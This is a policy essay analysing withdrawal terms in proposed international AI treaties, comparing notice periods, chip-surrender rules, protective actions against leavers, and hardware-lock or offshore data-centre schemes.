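Governments have often accepted treaties without an exit clause, which counts against the claim that states insist on one. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and neither did more than half of the security agreements that Koremenos and Nau sampled. But a government that signs such a treaty keeps its army and its factories, so it can still leave if it is willing to break the law. An AI agreement with inspectors in every data centre and locks inside the chips might remove that option. Whether states insist on an exit also matters mainly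 for the few that could train the largest models, above all the United States and China, and nobody has yet asked either of them to sign such an agreement.

The danger from a single country leaving is also easy to exaggerate. *AI data centers*, an overview by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, puts the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. If a Chinese technology giant is that far behind at one of its main sites, most countries that left now would be unable to build anything dangerous for years. That protection may not last, because better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given capability roughly threefold a year. If that continued, then after about two and a half years a site with 7 per cent of the largest site's capacity could do what the largest can do now.

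Even if both claims are true, a safe exit is useful only to a state that wants to leave for some reason other than building a forbidden system. It might believe, for example, that the inspectors are biased or that the rules have spread to harmless research. A state that wants to build a forbidden system gains nothing from an exit that prevents it from doing so.

### Leaving without the chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, have drafted the strictest exit terms. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work, for as long as it remains too dangerous, which they think could be decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban some research. The agreement would have no end date. Under Article XV,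 a member would leave as follows:

1. It decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests, the test that nuclear treaties use.
2. It gives 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement's monitoring.
3. During those months it helps to certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its AI chips and advanced chip-making equipment out of the country, into hands that the Executive Council approves, or disable them permanently.
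4. Once it has left, the members may still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

The version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has almost the same wording, but the notice goes to a different body, the ISIA.

The surrender rule covers any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, so a university department or a hospital group that runs its own models could lose its machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the computing hardware in a large AI data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of server power. A state with ten gigawatts would be giving up hardware that had cost about $300 billion, and Article XV does not mention compensation.

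Article XII, "Protective Actions", sets out what members may do after a state leaves. Outside emergencies, they must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, a member may sabotage a dangerous AI project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must explain publicly what would make it stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The Executive Council reviews each action, and the other members promise not to retaliate for one that meets these conditions. The cited precedents are the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

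MIRI's researchers want these barriers because one departure could set off a race. They point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions. They acknowledge that they did not readily find a past treaty that made countries give up so much when they left. American nuclear cooperation agreements offer a partial precedent. They let the United States demand its material and equipment back if the partner ends its inspection agreement with the IAEA, but this right covers only what the United States supplied. An AI treaty could copy this for chips a country bought because it was a member, but the precedent does not extend to chips the country made itself or owned before it joined.

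The draft also leaves unclear whether surrendering chips is a condition of leaving or a separate duty. If it is a condition, a state that kept its chips would remain a party after the 12 months. If it is a separate duty, the state would have left but would be in breach. The United States' unpaid dues raised the same question when it left WHO. A government determined to build superintelligence would probably keep its chips and accept the breach, so the surrender rule would most burden governments that left for other reasons and meant to obey the law.

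### A five-year agreement

Finke's July 2026 proposal starts from the question of when limits on AI should end. The paper compares seven possible "relaxation conditions", or rules for loosening or ending the limits, on four criteria. Accuracy is how closely a condition tracks whether it has become safe to go on. Verifiability is whether the parties can check that the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom each state keeps to make its own decisions, and precedent is whether earlier treaties have used a similar condition.

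| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Precedent | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| None; the limits are permanent | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | High | Medium |
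| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Parties specify the condition later | Not applicable | Not applicable | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. For example, an absence of incidents gets a medium rating for accuracy, although Finke concedes that it is far from sufficient evidence of safety. A state that wanted to keep the limits could also deliberately cause incidents.

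Preparedness has the best rating for accuracy, but nobody can yet specify how much preparedness is enough. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had lifted its limits because of the first result would have lifted them too soon.

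Finke therefore combines three rows of the table. The limits would apply from the start and the agreement would last five years. In that time the parties would set up an organisation to draft conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties themselves would have to accept the conditions, so the organisation could not impose rules that were too lax or too strict. If they had not agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

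In this design, a member that wants the limits to end can refuse to agree to anything, and after five years the limits end for every member. Finke suggests that the treaty could instead name a smaller group of parties whose agreement would be enough. That would stop a single holdout from ending the limits, but states outside the group would be subject to conditions they had not accepted.

Of the grounds for exit, extraordinary events have the worst combined rating for accuracy and verifiability. Finke includes them mainly because a country outside the agreement might be able to build frontier AI, and members would then need a way to respond. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the exit clause altogether, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Non-Proliferation treaties.

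The naval treaty is weak support for having no exit, because it ruled out exit only for about its first 14 years, after which Japan ended it. It better supports a fixed period without exit, which in Finke's design would last only five years. A government might well accept five years without an exit but refuse a permanent ban without one. Finke's condition may also be more realistic than it sounds. If the United States and China both joined and controlled chip exports, there might be no capable outsider left, so the most important version of the agreement would have no exit.

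### Exit terms in two other proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) follows the nuclear model closely. Its proposed treaty would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A state could leave six months after notifying the UN Secretary-General and stating which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. It would keep all its hardware. The other parties would know where its large concentrations of chips were, because members must report them, but would no longer have the right to inspect them. The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, so an early exit could leave just one state in it.

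*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Public safety institutes would audit models above a computing threshold, and governments would have to pause any model that the institutes judged too risky. The recommended provisions don't cover withdrawal, notice or duration. If negotiators adopted them unchanged, whether a state could leave would depend on the Vienna Convention's vague rule for treaties that don't mention withdrawal. Because the treaty could stop a country's most valuable AI projects, negotiators should settle whether states can leave before they adopt it.

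| Proposal | Duration | Notice | Hardware on exit | Action against a state that has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Unlimited | 12 months | Removed or disabled | Sanctions, sabotage or force |
| Finke | Five years, with a possible two more | Four months | No surrender | Not covered |
| Miotti and Wasil | Not stated | Six months | No surrender | Not covered |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Not stated | Not stated | Not covered | Not covered |

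### A data centre outside the treaty

The length of the notice period should depend partly on how fast an outsider can build a large data center. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), the largest sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Epoch AI's November overview says that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* notes that low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days. Other governments could therefore see the ground being cleared quite early, but they would find it harder to tell what the building was for.

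Suppose a non-member starts clearing land for a one-gigawatt AI data centre on 1 January 2028. A member of the treaty studies images of the site, decides that it is meant for a forbidden training run, and gives notice of withdrawal on 1 July 2028. The member already has data centres large enough for such a run, and either country would need four months to train the model. If the treaty requires four months' notice, the member can start training on 1 November 2028 and finish on 1 March 2029. If it requires 12 months' notice, the member can start on 1 July 2029 and finish on 1 November 2029.

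| Non-member's building time | Non-member's model ready | Member's position with four months' notice | Member's position with 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 1 June 2029 | 3 months ahead | 5 months behind |
| 24 months | 1 May 2030 | 14 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 43 months | 1 December 2031 | 33 months ahead | 25 months ahead |

The notice period affects which side starts training first only if the non-member builds very fast. To start no later than the non-member, the member has to give notice early enough for the notice period to end by the time the non-member's site is ready. If the site takes 13 months to build, the member has nine months to detect it and decide with four months' notice, but only one month with 12. Waiting for clearer evidence, such as a finished roof, uses up some of that time. Epoch AI assumes that a site typically needs 150 days from a finished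 roof to first operation, so a member that waited for the roof would have about a month left to decide with four months' notice, and would already be about seven months late with 12.

The building times come from American sites, and a country with less experience or fewer chips would probably take longer. A non-member that already had a suitable data centre, or could rent one abroad, would not need to build one, so either notice period would be too long.

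The example also assumes that finishing first helps. It might, if the danger is that a hostile government will use the system against others. If the danger is that nobody can control such a system, a member that leaves and wins the race only makes the disaster happen sooner. MIRI's researchers hold the second view, so their draft would prevent this member from racing by requiring it to hand over or disable its chips by July 2029. The member would have to rely on the coalition to stop work on the site, and it would have a better chance of getting that protection if it stayed in the agreement.

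### Notice periods and faster chips

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), gives a reason to distrust any fixed notice period. It models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop developing stronger AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the later the follower breaks the pause, the faster it progresses. It would catch up with the paused leader in 12 months if it broke the pause immediately, 8.61 months if it did so after a year, and 5.74 months if it did so after two.

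Suppose the leader gives notice on the day the follower starts catching up. With a four-month notice period, the leader would be free of the agreement eight months before the follower caught up if this happened at the beginning of the pause, 4.6 months before if it happened a year in, and 1.7 months before if it happened two years in. With a 12-month notice period, the leader would be free just as the follower caught up if this happened at the beginning, but two years in, it would have to wait more than six months after being overtaken. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up even at the beginning, so a leader with a four-month notice period would have less than two weeks to spare.

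The same shrinking window makes secret cheating harder to deter. In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time, and 1 if both race. If *p* is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, cheating does not pay as long as

3.2(1 − *p*) + 1*p* ≤ 2.5, so *p* ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

The required 32 per cent chance of detection is low, and a country that cheated anyway would still escape detection about two times in three. But as the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to reach 32 per cent. After 18.9 months, monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would move that point to 31.8 months.

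The 18.9-month figure rests on invented payoffs and on catch-up times taken from a scenario, so it is not a forecast. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Parties that expected a long pause would need to review the notice period regularly, or stop their computing power from growing.

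### When the leaver is preparing to race

Now suppose there is no outside threat, and the member gives notice on 1 July 2028 because it wants to train a system the agreement forbids as soon as it can. The other members take two months to decide they must leave too, and give notice on 1 September.

Suppose one member gives notice on 1 July 2028 and the others give notice on 1 September. With a four-month notice period, the first member is free to leave on 1 November 2028 and the others on 1 January 2029. With a 12-month period, the dates are 1 July and 1 September 2029. The first member has a two-month head start in both cases because the others waited two months to give notice, so lengthening everyone's notice period doesn't reduce it. A clause letting the remaining members leave on the same day as the first would remove the head start, but would also make it easier for the whole agreement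 to collapse in a day.

A longer notice period gives the other members more time to negotiate, impose sanctions and strengthen their defences while inspectors are still in place, but it also gives the departing member more time to build. If that member started a 13-month data-centre project on the day it gave notice, it would have nine months of work remaining when it withdrew under the four-month rule, and one month under the 12-month rule. The longer period therefore protects the other members only if the treaty also stops the departing member from adding computing power during the notice period. MIRI's draft goes further and requires the departing member to cut its computing power to almost nothing.

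Members need a long notice period, with a freeze on construction, in case one of them leaves to race ahead on dangerous AI, but they need to be able to leave quickly if a state outside the agreement is racing. A treaty could normally require 12 months' notice and reduce it to four if a panel confirmed that another state was breaking the limit or building facilities to do so. The panel would need to decide within weeks, and members would have to trust it with intelligence about a rival's sites.

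### Is this still a right to leave?

A state that leaves under MIRI's Article XV loses its hardware and still faces force if it tries to build superintelligence. It no longer has to admit inspectors, report its researchers' work or accept American and Chinese auditors in its laboratories, but unlike members, it cannot go on using chips for permitted purposes in monitored buildings. For most complaints a government might have about the agreement, leaving would make its position worse.

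The drafters reply that nobody, inside or outside the coalition, can be allowed to create superintelligence, because it would threaten every country wherever someone built it. On this view, no state had a right to build it before the agreement, so a state that leaves has lost nothing it was entitled to. Handing over its chips also protects the departing state, since the others then have less reason to attack it. This is a strong reply if leaders come to believe that the danger is as great as MIRI's researchers think, because few people would defend a country's right to leave a treaty and then endanger everyone else.

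The reply justifies the ban better than it justifies making a departing state surrender its chips. The draft does not require states outside the agreement to hand over the chips they already have, though the coalition would restrict their supply and might use force against a project to build superintelligence. A state that joins and later leaves would therefore be treated more harshly than one that never joined. This would give governments with large data centres and doubts about the coalition a reason to stay out, and the coalition most needs such governments.

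Continuing to threaten force against a state that has left is also legally doubtful. The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and an AI agreement cannot widen those exceptions. The draft relies on a right of pre-emptive self-defence that many governments reject. One could argue that the state consented to Article XII when it joined, but the state would reply that it withdrew that consent when it left.

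Article XV is better described as a right to resign from the organisation while the ban stays in place. An agreement of this kind may not be able to safely offer more, but governments should understand this limit when they sign, because a "right to withdraw" usually gives a state its old freedom back.

A milder penalty would let leavers keep the chips they have but cut off new supplies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that failed to comply with an international agency's safeguards. A leaver's chips would slowly fall behind everyone else's. The penalty would treat leavers and outsiders alike, so it would not discourage states from joining. It would have much less effect on a country that makes its own chips and would not stop a leaver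 from using its existing chips on the day it left.

A country that leaves also needs more than chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, warns that a country with AI systems that can do AI research may be able to break out of the agreement's limits very quickly, even with limited computing power. Countries might therefore have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and it would be difficult to verify that they had. A country that gave up all its chips but kept a hidden copy could rent chips elsewhere and start again.

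### A body that nobody can leave

If members cannot realistically leave, the body that governs them has less reason to treat them well. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus among its own members, while other parties can only recommend amendments. The Coalition Technical Body can change definitions, such as what counts as forbidden research, unless the Council vetoes it. Inspecting a suspected site also requires consensus in the Council, so apparently only a state with a seat there could block an inspection of itself.

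The Council could extend the research ban to a method that a smaller member's companies use for medical software. The member might believe that the real purpose is to protect American and Chinese competitors, but it would have no vote on the change. If it ignored the ban, the Council could call for sanctions or make it give up hardware. If it left, it would have to give up its hardware anyway. Hirschman argued that a credible threat to leave makes others listen, but this member's threat would be weak because everyone knows how much it would lose by leaving.

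MIRI's researchers discuss a related worry that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers to become more authoritarian. They answer that the alternative is worse, since a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might give ten people more power than any government has ever had. They also recommend a narrow mandate, transparency and control by several countries. Their comparison is a reason to prefer the agreement to a race, but not to prefer this version to one that protects members better, such as by giving every party a vote on amendments or creating an independent court that could strike down a definition.

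Limits could also stay in place after they stop being useful. The draft lists possible conditions for lifting them, including years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, but leaves the details open. A single Council member that benefits from the freeze could hold up an amendment to end it. Finke's five-year term handles this problem much better, but it would let the limits lapse when members disagree.

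A ban on superintelligence can outlast the organisation that monitors it. Members could make the ban permanent, or very hard to repeal, while keeping the power to replace the inspectorate by a two-thirds vote. A government with a grievance against the inspectors could then campaign to replace them without asking anyone to accept a new AI race, though it would still need allies to win the vote.

### Data centres abroad and locks on chips

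A country's promise to surrender its AI hardware on leaving an agreement would be more believable if the surrender did not depend on its cooperation. One way to achieve this is to put the hardware abroad from the start. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would make a collapse of the deal reversible by letting each country destroy the other's new computing power. Each country would either give its rival kill switches or put its new data centres in a third country, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The data centres would then be close to the rival's territory, and destroying them would be less likely to start a war than an attack on the owner's soil.

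This would also help with the problem Gan describes. If a country's computing power doubled every six months and all the new machines went abroad, the machines at home would provide a sixteenth of its total after two years. A country that left the agreement would have roughly the computing power it had when it joined, and the other countries would keep more of their time to respond.

Companies already put large numbers of AI chips in foreign countries. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* cites reports that the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. But the American companies went to a friendly country and expect to keep their machines. It would be much harder to persuade a government to put its best computers within easy reach of its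 main rival.

The host would also gain power, since it could seize the machines or threaten to cut their electricity. Its population would live beside a target that two great powers had agreed in advance to destroy if their deal failed. A one-gigawatt site would also need a large share of Mongolia's current generating capacity. If the same machines served ordinary customers, such as the hospital in the data-centre example, those customers would lose service when the deal collapsed, whoever was to blame.

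Shared control of the chips avoids the need for a host. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. This processor could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. MIRI's commentary mentions a simpler version, in which new chips would stop working unless several parties kept approving their use. If a state left, the others would withhold approval and its chips would stop working.

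The number of approvals required matters as much as the number of votes required in a council. Suppose five governments hold keys. If all five must approve every month, any one of them can shut down the chips of a member that has done nothing wrong, perhaps to win a trade dispute. If one approval is enough, a single ally can keep a leaver's chips running. Requiring three prevents any one government from doing either, but three governments could still withhold approval together to shut down a fourth's chips. A hacker who found a way to block the approvals could also shut down much of the world's AI at once.

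A fixed set of rules inside the chips might be less open to abuse than a switch controlled by rivals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that changing the rules could require digital signatures from several states, giving each a lasting say over how the others use AI. If the agreement broke down, the old rules would stay in the chips and prevent a sudden rush into forbidden projects. A state that can make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing ones without the rules, but the others would have time to react.

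These devices would therefore make it almost impossible for a country without a chip industry to leave, while China or another chip producer could still leave slowly. The hardware also can't be trusted that much yet, since the designers of the sealed chips expect early versions to compromise on security. Until it improves, a country that relied on the locks would also want inspectors to check that the chips were where they were supposed to be.
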